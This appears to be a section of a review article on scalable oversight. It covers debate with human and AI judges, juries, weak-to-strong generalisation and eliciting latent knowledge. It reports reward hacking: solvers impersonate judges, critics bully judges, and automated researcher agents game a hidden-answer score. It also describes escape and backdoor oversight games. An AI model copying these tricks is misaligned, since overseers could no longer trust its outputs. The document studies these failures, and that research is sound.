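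To make the comparison fairer, the researchers instructed AI judges to hold either the true or the false general view. Debate raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 91.4% to 93.4% when it held the true view, but lowered it from 13.1% to 8.1% when it held the false one. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy across both views rose from 50.3% to 60.1%.

These instructions told the model to answer from its assigned viewpoint but to change its mind if the debate gave it strong enough reasons. A model that kept a false view may have been unconvinced by the evidence, or it may have been playing its assigned role, which human judges did not have. The results are a good reason not to assume that AI judges benefit from debate as people do, but they are little evidence of how debate affects an AI judge that is sincerely mistaken.

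### Juries

Debaters who train against one judge can learn her particular weaknesses. Konstantinos Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, argues that they can steer a debate towards the questions she tends to get wrong. In *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* (2026), Voudouris proposes a jury as a partial remedy.

By Condorcet's jury theorem, a jury improves on its members if they are usually right and make independent mistakes. With five such jurors, each right with probability *p*, the chance of a correct majority is

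$$10p^3(1-p)^2 + 5p^4(1-p) + p^5$$

The three terms are the chances that exactly three, four or five jurors are right. At *p* = 0.6 they are 0.346, 0.259 and 0.078, so the jury is right 68% of the time. At *p* = 0.4 it is right only 32% of the time. If all five jurors make the same mistakes, the jury is right no more often than a single juror.

A jury can also do well in a test and fail in training. Suppose jurors are right 70% of the time on four-fifths of all questions, but a common bias leaves them right only 20% of the time on the remaining fifth. Each juror's average is 60%, and a majority of five is right 68% of the time, about the same as if each juror had a 60% chance of being right on every question, independently of the others. But the majority is right on 84% of the ordinary questions and only 6% of the others. If a dishonest debater learns to steer every dispute to the second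 kind, the jury would do worse than a single juror, who would still be right 20% of the time. This is what Voudouris means when he warns that pooling verdicts can amplify an error.

Carro and colleagues tried several kinds of jury, keeping the groups small because supervision has to stay cheap. In the discussion experiment, two to four people read a debate, answered separately and then talked for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator. Individual accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% before the discussion to 62.2% after. This is some evidence on UK AISI's open question of whether judges should confer, though a longer discussion might help more.

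Voting did better, and weighting each vote by the person's confidence gave the best result of the study, with accuracy rising from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after. The researchers calculated this by grouping verdicts from the debate and discussion experiments and counting how often a group was right, not by running a separate experiment. Individuals in those experiments were right 61.3% of the time after a debate, so the debate accounts for most of the rise and the voting for about four points. Three independent jurors who are each right 61.3% of the time would reach 67% by simple majority, so the gain from voting is about what the theory predicts.

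AI judges on a panel can make the same errors. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%, mostly because panels with a correct majority switched to a wrong answer during discussion. Enlarging a panel from three judges to seven didn't reliably help under any voting or discussion rule. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% when the seven judges came from different models, but slightly lowered it when they were copies of one model. The judges on the mixed panels also had different invented personalities, so it's unclear which kind of variety helped.

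### Tolerating an unknown share of errors

A jury can't correct a mistake that nearly everyone makes. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, suggests designing the debate so that it can survive some of these mistakes, even if nobody knows where they are. His assumption is that people are wrong about no more than a small share ε of the questions a debate might put to them:

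$$\Pr_{x \sim \mu}\big[H(x) \text{ is wrong}\big] \le \varepsilon$$

Here *x* is a question, *H*(*x*) is the human answer, and μ describes how often each question comes up.

Alice defends a statement and Bob attacks it. Bob may choose up to a fraction ε of the questions and, whenever the debate reaches one of them, replace the human answer with any answer he likes. Alice wins only if she has an argument that survives the most damaging choice Bob could make. The real human errors are one of the choices open to Bob, so an argument that survives every choice also survives the real errors.

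Suppose Alice's conclusion follows if any six of ten human judgements are in her favour. She then wins if Bob can overturn at most four, whereas he would need to overturn only one if her conclusion depended on all ten. As with prover–estimator debate, this protection has the drawback of rejecting true statements that have no robust argument.

Bob's set of questions could be far too long to write down, so Irving would freeze a copy of Bob at the start, called Cliff, and ask it about each question as it comes up. Asking Cliff about a random sample of questions would show whether it objects to more than the permitted share. The drawback is that Cliff must have worked out a great deal in advance.

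Deciding which questions to count is harder. People might be right about 99% of the questions they normally encounter, but trained debaters could steer towards strange questions that almost nobody asks. People could be wrong about nearly all of these without exceeding the 1% error limit. Developers could instead count errors among the questions that trained debaters reach, which they can observe, but they would still have to assume that people answer 99% of those questions correctly.

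Wei Dai, commenting on the proposal, asked how anyone could choose ε. Irving wants assumptions about people that experiments can verify, but many important questions have no ground truth to compare human answers with, so no experiment can measure how many of those answers are wrong. Wei Dai also doubted that many true statements would survive. If ε is 1% and there are a million possible questions, Bob can overturn 10,000 answers. A debate about one narrow subject may depend on only a few hundred answers, and Bob could overturn them all.

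Irving suggested two ways to set ε. The first is to estimate the error rate by comparing ordinary answers with those from larger, more expert teams given more time, in cases where such teams are more accurate. This reveals mistakes that the extra effort corrects, but not biases that the experts share. The second is to raise ε until the system stops making progress on useful work, then lower it slightly. Irving admitted that this "isn't amazing". It bases ε on how cautious the system can be while still doing useful work, and people's real error rate could be higher than ε.

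## Training a stronger model with a weaker AI judge

In the debates with human judges, the debaters never learned from the verdicts. Training them would take far more verdicts than people can give. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) scored 64 answers at each of at least 150 training steps, so one run of this small experiment needed at least 9,600 verdicts. At ten minutes each, a person would need at least 1,600 hours to give them. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton add that an AI agent's attempt at a single task can run to millions of tokens. They expect developers to use each generation of AI systems to judge the next, an approach called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). People would write the rules of the debate and audit the results.

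To study this, researchers train a model on the verdicts of a weaker AI judge. They choose tasks with known answers but usually keep the answers out of training, so they can measure whether the model is getting better or only more convincing.

### The first successful debate training

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) was the first paper to show that training debaters could make a judge more accurate. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to argue about stories that the judge, GPT-4-Turbo, couldn't read. The original GPT-4-Turbo agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time, so they first fine-tuned it on human verdicts from earlier debate experiments. Two copies of the debater then argued for assigned answers, one right and one wrong, and training favoured speeches that raised the judge's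 confidence in the speaker's side.

The judge was four percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debaters than with the debaters at the start of training. Training consultants the same way made it no more accurate. The trained debaters quoted nearly twice as many words from the stories, while the consultants mostly repeated their own quotations. Debaters that persuaded this judge also tended to persuade GPT-4o, which was not used in training (a correlation of 0.98 between win rates). For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests they had learned tricks specific to their judge.

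Most of debate's advantage over consultancy seems to have come from the judge reading both sides, with little from the debaters' replies to each other. Across all stages of training, the judge was right in 77% of debates and 68% of consultancies. When it read two consultants who argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's arguments, it was right 75% of the time. Because the debaters had to defend assigned answers, the experiment couldn't show whether debate training improves a model's own answers.

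### A solver, a critic and a weaker judge

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the Google DeepMind paper behind Brown-Cohen and Kenton's post. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics problems. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed the same throughout and could solve about 67% of the problems itself. The trained model started slightly below that rate and soon passed it.

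The trained model learns two roles, solver and critic. A debate goes as follows:

1. The solver reasons privately, then writes a solution for the others to read.
2. The critic reads the solution, reasons privately, and writes a critique. Its limit is 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and it loses reward for exceeding it.
3. The judge reads the solution and the critique and decides whether the solver's final answer is correct. It does this eight times.
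4. The solver's reward, *r*, is the share of the eight votes in its favour. The critic's reward is 1 − *r*.

If six votes favour the solver, the solver earns 0.75 and the critic earns 0.25. After training, developers keep only the solver's first answer from the debate.

Kenton and colleagues compared this with a baseline, in which the judge scores the solution without a critique, and with a verifiable reward from the answer key. On problems that the model hadn't trained on, accuracy peaked at 72.63% for the baseline, 74.74% for debate and 77.30% for the verifiable reward. Debate therefore recovered

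$$\frac{74.74 - 72.63}{77.30 - 72.63} = \frac{2.11}{4.67} \approx 45\%$$

of the gap. This percentage is imprecise, because the whole gap is under five points and the 77.30% comes from a single training run. If the true ceiling were 75.85%, the lower end of its 95% interval, the same gain would close 66% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate's peak beats the baseline's at 99.9%, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

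### Why a stable judge matters more than two points

The baseline's accuracy peaked at 72.63%, but the researchers could identify that peak only because they had the answers. After that, its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. A developer without the answers would see only the rising reward and keep training. With debate, accuracy levelled off near its peak, so training for too long did little harm.

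The difference was in the judge's verdicts. Kenton and colleagues tracked them with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 if every verdict is correct and 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the truth:

$$\text{MCC} = (t - f)\,\sqrt{\frac{p\,(1-p)}{q\,(1-q)}}$$

Here *t* is the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and *f* is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. *p* is the share of all answers that are right, and *q* is the share of all answers that the judge accepts. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right, and the judge accepts 63 of these and 6 of the 30 wrong ones, which gives an MCC of 0.69. If the solver becomes more convincing and the judge accepts 68 right answers and 24 wrong ones, the MCC drops to 0.29, although 74% of the verdicts are still correct.

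In the baseline, the judge's MCC fell steadily during training. With debate, it stayed stable for much longer.

The baseline solver had learned crude tricks. It wrote comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, adopted an authoritative tone, or declared the problem flawed. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions included impersonation. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Learning to convince the judge carried over to new problems more easily than learning to solve them. Kenton and colleagues suggest this is because such tricks can work on any problem, while a mathematical technique helps with only some.

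With debate, the solver still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed, but it didn't develop the same tricks. Kenton and colleagues don't fully understand why. They also tried two other methods. Showing the judge two solutions side by side led to faster reward hacking than the baseline, and making the solver write in short numbered steps gave lower accuracy.

The reward shaped the models' behaviour much more than their instructions did. The researchers instructed the critic, in one version of its prompt, to confirm correct solutions, but it learned to attack almost every solution because agreeing with the solver reduced its reward. In another test, they instructed the solver to give wrong answers. Training overrode this instruction too, and accuracy peaked at about the same level as usual. Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild test, since a model that had acquired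 a harmful aim through training might be harder to correct than one that had only been prompted to give wrong answers.

### Critics that overwhelm the judge

Debate worked only after the researchers limited the length of critiques. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote much more and won almost every debate, and the solver's accuracy collapsed. This judge tended to favour longer text. The critic could also read the solution before choosing what to criticise, whereas the solver had to write a solution that would hold up against any criticism. When a judge rejects nearly everything, right and wrong solutions earn almost the same reward, so training does little to make the solver more accurate.

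Even with a word limit, the critic used bold type and capital letters and demanded that the judge reject the solution. Brown-Cohen and Kenton don't object to the critic's lies in themselves, because developers discard the critiques and want the solver to withstand the strongest possible attack. They worry more that a critic limited to 150 words may be unable to explain a subtle error, and that the judge may then accept a wrong solution that a longer critique would have exposed.

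A similar experiment by another team in 2026 had a less reassuring result. The solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to condemn both correct and incorrect solutions in harsh, emotive language, and the judge rejected more and more correct answers. In longer debates, the critic learned to agree with the solution at first and attack it only in the last turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

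A solver can improve while its judge becomes less accurate, as long as the judge still rewards right answers more often than wrong ones. Suppose 90% of solutions are right, and the judge accepts 80% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. A harsher critic might reduce these acceptance rates to 40% and 10%. The share of correct verdicts would fall from 79% to 45%, but the judge would still be 30 percentage points more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one, down from 50. Training would still push the solver towards right answers, though more weakly than before.

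Kenton and colleagues think the other team's task was too easy for its models. The trained model could already solve most of the problems, and the judge could recognise most of the right answers. They believe this is why the team made the task artificially harder by limiting the model's private reasoning to 768 tokens. In their own experiment, the model still had plenty to learn about solving problems and criticising solutions. This explanation is plausible but untested, and the experiments also differed in other ways. The other team's critic could write several hundred words, and Kenton and colleagues' critic became dominant when its length was not limited.

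### When a critic helps

Whether a critic helps the judge also depends on the choice of models. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* compared AI judges' verdicts with and without a critic on programming problems and grid puzzles, without training any of the models. The critic helped in three of five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge. In those three, judges accepted 7.3 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers and rejected about as many right ones as they did without the critic. Accepting fewer wrong answers is more valuable for training than rejecting fewer right ones, because the model learns to repeat wrong answers that the judge accepts.

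In those three pairings, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic wrote. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's claims without checking them. The judge gpt-oss-20B, for example, did its own checking in 67–82% of correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. Both conditions were absent from the same two pairings, so *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* can't show whether either would be enough alone. Five pairings are also too few to establish a general rule.

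Arcadia Alignment, a research group, looked for a cheap way to predict the effects of debate training. For each question, its researchers had a model write 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique. They then selected the texts that did best with the judge, which imitates training without changing the model. In a debate without rebuttals, the ideal solver would choose the solution *a* that does best against the most damaging critique *c*:

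$$\max_a \min_c J(a,c)$$

Here *J* is the judge's estimate of the probability that the solution is right. Suppose a judge initially gives one solution 90% and another 70%, but the best critiques reduce these to 40% and 60%. Selecting by the judge's estimate would favour the first solution before the critiques and the second after them.

When Arcadia Alignment's researchers selected solutions using only the judge's verdicts, accuracy rose by 20 points on grid puzzles but fell on programming problems. Adding a critic countered the fall. Selecting the most effective critiques brought no significant further gain, so an ordinary critic seemed to be enough. The main results come from only 28 questions, so small gains would have been hard to detect.

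This finding is hard to reconcile with Kenton and colleagues' early experiments, in which critics that didn't learn alongside the solver gave no improvement over the baseline. The results may differ because picking the best of 10 or 20 solutions exploits the judge much less than a long training run does. A better critic adds little if the solver hasn't yet learned to get past an ordinary one. Comparing fixed and learning critics over the same long training run would settle this. The answer matters in practice because training both roles is slower and harder to keep stable.

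The evidence on rebuttals is also mixed. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, rebuttals changed hardly any verdicts. Arcadia Alignment found that they raised accuracy on programming problems and grid puzzles but lowered it on formal proofs. Kenton and colleagues saw no benefit with their usual judge. But when they weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, a rebuttal raised the solver's accuracy almost to the level reached with the usual judge. The rebuttals were full of capital letters and accusations against the critic, so the judge may have benefited mainly from having a second side to weigh.

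### How far behind the judge can be

Kenton and colleagues' weakened judge was also easier to hack. Future judges may be much further behind the models they supervise, so it would help to know whether the size of that gap matters or only the judge's own ability.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) used four games to study the gap in ability between an overseer and an adversary. In Mafia, villagers try to identify a hidden killer. In the debate game, a judge tries to pick the right side. In Backdoor Code, the overseer inspects a program for hidden sabotage, and in Wargames, the overseer tries to stop a fictional AI system from escaping. The researchers gave each model an Elo rating in each role, as in chess, and measured how these ratings changed with the model's general ability.

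They used the results to estimate how well *nested oversight* would work. In this approach, a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so the overall probability of success is

$$\prod_j \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(A_j - G_j)/400}}$$

where *G* is the overseer's rating at step *j* and *A* is the adversary's. Engels and colleagues calculated the best number of steps for each game when the final system was 400 Elo points ahead of the first overseer in general ability. In chess, a player who is 400 points behind can expect to score about 9%.

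| Game | Estimated success rate at a gap of 400 points |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The rates fall further for stronger systems. Debate's lead is less impressive than it looks, because a judge choosing at random between two sides would be right half the time. The games were also fairly artificial. For instance, a model playing an AI system trying to escape only had to describe its plan to a narrator.

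More encouragingly, the debate ratings show that on a test of common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges but no better at misleading a judge, so the outcome depended far more on the judge's ability than on the debaters'. Engels and colleagues found a similar pattern on two of three other question sets. However, they didn't train the debaters to win, and training could teach a capable model to exploit a judge in ways it wouldn't otherwise try.

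Wang trained small models (0.5 or 1.5 billion parameters) against judges, without debate, on school word problems. The judges were mostly larger than the trained models, and they answered yes or no to each solution without reasoning first. An AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, did all the computation and drafted the paper under Wang's direction.

None of the 12 combinations of model and judge raised average accuracy by more than four percentage points, though the judges accepted more answers after training in all 11 combinations where Wang recorded acceptance. The worst result came with a judge of 1 billion parameters, which accepted 62% of the smaller model's answers before training and all of them afterwards, while the model's accuracy fell from 33% to 2%. With a judge of 7 billion parameters, acceptance rose from 47% to 58% and accuracy stayed at 33%. The wrong answers were mostly fluent solutions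 with ordinary mistakes. For example, the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted a solution in which every step was right until the model added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31.

Training on the correct answers raised the larger model's accuracy by 5.4 points, so the AI judges were at least part of the reason for its lack of progress. The smaller model made no clear progress even with correct answers.

Wang mainly asked whether the speed at which a model learns to fool its judge depends on the judge itself or on how far the judge is ahead of the model. In one comparison that Wang had planned in advance, a 3-billion-parameter judge was further ahead of the smaller trained model than a 7-billion-parameter judge was of the larger one, but it was fooled about 3.5 times sooner. If the size of the lead determined the speed, it should have been fooled later. Better judges also let through fewer wrong answers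 in the end (the rank correlation between a judge's initial skill and how badly it was fooled was −0.69). Size alone didn't determine this, because judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters from three different developers performed very differently.

With only 12 combinations, Wang can't formally separate the effect of the judge's skill from that of the gap. Only one judge was smaller than the model it judged, and it was about as good at the problems. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about a judge much weaker than the trained model, which is the case that matters most for oversight.

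### What AI judges can't show about people

These experiments are direct evidence about AI judges, which developers may well use for training, but much weaker evidence about people. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the judge and the trained model had similar designs and training data, so they may share blind spots that people don't have. People have other weaknesses. They might accept a proof that is too long to check, though few would accept one because it includes a comment saying the judge is convinced. Carro and colleagues found that the same debates could affect people and AI judges very differently.

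A human judge also changes while judging. Kenton and colleagues' AI judge had no memory of earlier debates, so a trick that worked once could keep working. A person who saw the same trick a hundred times might learn to ignore it, or might be too tired by then to check anything. An experiment with a frozen AI judge can't show which would happen.

The judge in Kenton and colleagues' study could solve two-thirds of the problems itself. It had to decide whether the final answer was right, so even after finding a mistake in the reasoning, it might still need to work out the correct answer. Someone supervising research that only the AI can do couldn't work out the answer themselves. For tasks without answer keys, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest using a more powerful AI judge in place of ground truth. This would reveal the weaker judge's mistakes only where the stronger judge doesn't make the same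 ones.

Arnesen and colleagues came closest to imitating human judges by fine-tuning their AI judge on human verdicts. But those verdicts were on debates from before the debaters were trained, and the trained debaters may have found arguments that affect people and the AI judge differently. Researchers could check this by showing people debates from before and after training, on questions with known answers. This would take hundreds of human verdicts instead of many thousands. If people became less accurate while the AI judge's accuracy held steady, the AI judge would be a poor substitute for them.

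## Generalising from tasks people can judge to tasks they cannot

Decomposition, critics and debate all aim to produce better judgements of hard tasks. The alternative is to train the model only on tasks people can judge reliably, and rely on it to generalise the intended behaviour to tasks they cannot. For example, a developer could reward honest answers to questions people can check, and hope the model also answers honestly when nobody can check. Leike described an extreme version, in which developers collect ordinary human feedback and hope the model has understood people's values well enough to act on them in tasks people cannot judge. He was sceptical but thought it worth testing.

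Training on tasks people can judge might generalise to tasks they cannot because a language model learns a great deal before anyone trains it on human verdicts. A model that can write complicated code probably has some information about whether the code does what the user asked. In that case, training on verdicts only has to get the model to use what it has already learned, which researchers call *elicitation*.

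### Weak-to-strong generalisation

In 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether a strong model could learn to outperform the weak model that supervised it. They trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples. They then trained a larger model on those labels, mistakes included. If the larger model does better than its supervisor, the result is called *weak-to-strong generalisation*. The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much computing power in pretraining as the smallest.

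They measured success by the performance gap recovered, given here as a percentage.

| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest models | Rewarding confidence: from about 25% to nearly 80% at the widest gap |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0% with the weakest supervisors, up to about 40% when the two models were close in size | Training models of intermediate size in between |
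| Predicting which ChatGPT answer people prefer | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Extra training on the conversations without the preferences: 10–20 points more |

The last task had the worst results, and it matters most for RLHF because it is the reward model's job. Leike took this as some evidence that RLHF will not keep working as models become more capable than the people who judge them. A strong model trained on those people's judgements might use much less of its ability than it could. In 2024 he thought people could still usually tell whether a chat assistant's answer was good, so they weren't yet weak supervisors on that task.

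A model can sometimes do better than the labels it learns from. Suppose a small model labels film reviews as positive or negative, and its only errors are on sarcastic reviews, which make up a tenth of the total and which it always gets wrong. A large model trained on these labels could learn to detect whether the writer liked the film, which matches 90% of the labels, or to detect words of praise, which matches all of them. With unlimited labels and training, it would learn the second rule and do no better than the small model. With limited training, it may learn the first rule instead if it already has a clear representation of what liking a film means.

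Burns and colleagues found that strong models copied some of their supervisors' mistakes, but larger ones copied fewer. When the strong model was much more capable than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training examples. On the language benchmarks, stopping training at peak accuracy would have recovered about 15 percentage points more of the performance gap, but finding that peak requires the correct answers.

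The method that rewards confidence pushes the strong model to trust itself when it disagrees with its supervisor. It minimises

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(p, w) + \alpha\,\mathrm{CE}(p, \hat p)$$

where *p* is the strong model's probability that a statement is true, *w* is the supervisor's label, and *p̂* is the strong model's own answer rounded to true or false. CE (cross-entropy) is a standard penalty for giving a low probability to the target answer. Suppose the supervisor labels a statement false, but the strong model thinks it is true. Ordinary training pushes *p* towards 0. With α at 0.75, the penalty is smallest at *p* = 0.75, so the strong model keeps its answer. This also protects the strong model's own mistakes, so it helps only if the model is usually right when the two disagree. It slightly lowered performance when the strong model was not much larger than its supervisor.

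Later theory supports the idea that disagreement is necessary. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, for one class of problems and under certain assumptions, the strong model's error is lower than its supervisor's by at least the amount they disagree. It also concludes that training for too long makes the strong model fit the supervisor's errors, and that the supervisor must be accurate and well calibrated, meaning its confidence matches how often it is right.

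### How this differs from human supervision

Burns and colleagues list two main differences between their experiment and people supervising a model more capable than themselves. Both could make the results too optimistic.

The first is that future models may find human mistakes much easier to imitate. Nobody had pretrained the strong models to predict what a smaller model would say, but language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing. A model that predicts people very well could learn to give the answer a person would give, right or wrong, instead of its own best answer.

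The other is that the strong models had probably seen people answer similar questions during pretraining. The largest ones did well on many benchmarks with only five examples in the prompt, so the weak labels may have done little more than indicate which task to do. Knowledge that no person has won't appear in human writing and may be harder to elicit. In a small test, Burns and colleagues used an old image classifier to supervise a newer model that had learned from images without any labels. The newer model still did much better than its supervisor, which suggests that weak-to-strong generalisation doesn't depend entirely on having seen the answers.

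The experiment also left out the last stage of RLHF, so it didn't test whether the reward models would stay reliable once another model was trained against them.

### Training on easy questions

Weak-to-strong training uses flawed labels on hard questions. In *easy-to-hard generalisation*, developers train the model only on questions that people can answer reliably, so the labels are correct, but the questions differ from the hard ones the model is meant to answer.

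Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested an extreme case in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They trained a *probe*, a simple formula applied to the numbers a model computes internally, to distinguish true from false statements about which of two numbers is larger. They then used the probe to distinguish safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones. They measured how often the probe ranked a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, so guessing would score 0.5. The probe scored 0.87 on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, but only 0.67 on one with 8 billion.

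A probe trained on comparing numbers can detect malicious commands, which is impressive. But a score of 0.87 means it still ranks the malicious sequence as safer in 13% of pairs, and a developer could not have predicted from the training data that the smaller model would do so much worse. Other methods needed examples of the commands themselves, and none scored above 0.75 when at least 99% of those examples were safe. This condition is realistic, since most of the code a company collects is harmless. The easy-to-hard probe was unaffected because it never used those examples.

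Training on easy questions, meaning those people answer correctly, avoids teaching the model people's mistakes. But on every such question, the true answer is also the answer people believe, so the model can't learn from the labels which of the two it should give.

### Training without labels

Some researchers leave out labels altogether. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, have a model label its own training data by looking for a set of labels that fit together. They score a set of labels *D* by

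$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all the other labels}) - \text{number of contradictions}$$

The first term is high when the model can predict the label *yᵢ* of each example *xᵢ* from the other labels, which suggests that the labels all express one idea. The second term stops the model from giving every example the same label, which could mean labelling both "lying is more harmless than honesty" and its reverse as true.

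The search starts with about eight random labels. At each step the program picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labels, and resolves any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises. Occasionally it also keeps a change that lowers the score, so that the search doesn't get stuck. The model then trains on the finished labels.

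| Task | No labels | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school maths problems | 77.0% | 78.1% with correct labels |
| Spotting common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% with correct labels |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless answer | 68.0% | 65.5% with human labels |
| Telling which of two blog posts a man wrote | 79.7% | 80.5% with correct labels |

On the third task, the correct answer is the one that most of four people preferred. Beating human labels there means predicting the majority better than a model trained on individual verdicts, which doesn't show that a model can go beyond human judgement. The blog posts are better evidence, because the writers' gender is a fact and human annotators got only 60% right. But those annotators labelled just 100 test examples, and guessing a writer's gender is an unusual skill, so the result may be weak evidence about judging research.

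The method also worked on a larger scale. Wen, Ankner and colleagues used it to label 5,000 comparisons, trained a reward model on those labels, and then used the reward model to train a version of Claude Sonnet 4. On average, the assistant scored as well as one trained with Anthropic's human labels. It did better on chat and safety but worse on maths and coding, perhaps because the human labels were more accurate there. A different reward model gave these scores, so they do not measure how often the assistant was right.

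Wen, Ankner and colleagues also designed a task to make the method fail. They counted a poem as better if it mentioned the sun, and asked a model which of two poems was better. The method did no better than guessing, since mentioning the sun has nothing to do with what the model has learned about good poems. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers an explanation for both the successes and the failure. Choosing the labels that fit together best amounts to choosing the ones that are simplest relative to the pretrained model. The method therefore finds the truth only when the truth is the simplest pattern in the data.

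Canavan and colleagues show that label-free and easy-to-hard methods can easily track a simpler feature instead of correctness. They tested several of these methods on maths problems with one right and one wrong solution. When the prompt mentioned a character who agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten percentage points. Adding extra punctuation reduced accuracy much less. In another test, the methods had to judge whether political statements were factually correct, and nearly all of them gave answers that matched the statements' political leaning better than their truth.

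The methods' confidence was also about as high on political value judgements, which have no factual answer, as on school maths. Combining several methods helped only partly. Canavan and colleagues didn't test weak-to-strong training or have the models reason before answering, so some methods might work better. But they point out that where nobody has the answers, any method can fail without anyone noticing.

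### Automating the research

Researchers can measure weak-to-strong generalisation with a single number, which makes it a convenient problem to give to AI agents. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 had to find the best way to train a 4-billion-parameter model on labels from a 0.5-billion-parameter model, mainly for predicting which chat answer people prefer. The agents chose their own ideas, ran experiments and shared what they found.

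Two human researchers spent seven days adjusting four methods from earlier work, the best of which recovered 23% of the gap. After five more days, Claude's best method had recovered 97%. The nine agents worked for a total of 800 hours, far more than the two people could have worked, and cost about $18,000.

The 97% is probably somewhat inflated. The agents could submit predictions for scoring without limit, and Wen, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge in the full report, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, that this let the agents tune their methods to the test. Tests on other tasks are better evidence. The best method recovered 94% of the gap on maths and 47% on code, which was still twice the best human result. Another of Claude's methods recovered 75% on maths but made the model worse on code.

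The agents also tried to game the task:

- On maths, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the strong model to pick that answer.
- On code, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked, although the task was to learn from the teacher's labels. They also worked out which models had written which programs, and which of those models were usually right.
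- Some agents trained with many different random starting points, kept whichever happened to score best, and used it to train the next model.
- Some changed one prediction at a time and watched whether the score rose, which revealed the hidden answers.

Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and limiting the number of submissions prevented them only when the limit was very strict.

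Anthropic then tried one of the methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with its own training systems. The improvement was half a percentage point, too small to distinguish from chance. Anthropic described this in its announcement as Claude's most effective method, but according to Wen, Qiu and colleagues it was one that had recovered 78% of the gap in the original experiment. The method estimates how likely the teacher is to be wrong about each example, partly from the strong model's own predictions, and corrects the labels before training. Sonnet's predictions were too weak to correct much when it had to answer with a single letter. Letting it reason first might have helped, but the researchers didn't try this.

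The study is good evidence that AI agents can make fast progress on a problem with a reliable score. But the score came from correct answers hidden from the agents, and developers won't have those for tasks people can't evaluate. Anthropic hopes that better weak-to-strong methods could eventually train AI systems to judge "fuzzier" work, such as planning a research project. In its August 2026 follow-up, Anthropic again used measurable targets, having Claude train models to do better on public benchmarks for failures such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

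### The guarded vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why generalisation from human labels might fail even with perfect data and unlimited training. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of cameras and machinery. The system predicts what the cameras will show after each possible series of actions, and people choose the actions whose predicted footage looks best. Some of the chosen actions might let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera.

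To predict the footage accurately, the system may have to work out that the diamond is gone. It then has *latent knowledge*, meaning information in its internal calculations that its output doesn't show. People want to ask it whether the diamond is still there, so they train it to answer questions about cases where they are sure of the answer.

Training could produce either of two kinds of model. A *direct translator* reports what its internal calculations indicate about the diamond. A *human simulator* predicts what a person watching the footage would believe and reports that. Both give the same answer when the footage is accurate. When a picture hides the theft, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, and the human simulator answers that it is safe.

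Suppose the training data consists of 10,000 cases that people have labelled correctly. The direct translator and the human simulator both match every label, so they earn the same reward, and more labels of this kind wouldn't change that. If people mislabel 20 of the cases because a theft was hidden from them, the direct translator matches 9,980 labels while the human simulator still matches all 10,000. These mistakes therefore favour the human simulator, and removing them would only make the rewards equal again.

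Researchers could stage thefts and label them correctly, since they would know where the diamond was. A model that simulates an ordinary viewer would then give wrong answers and lose reward. But a model could instead learn to predict what the people who wrote the labels believed. It would pass every staged test and still give the wrong answer when a real theft fooled everyone. Extra cameras or AI assistants would help people label more cases correctly, but a model can likewise learn to simulate a person with that extra help.

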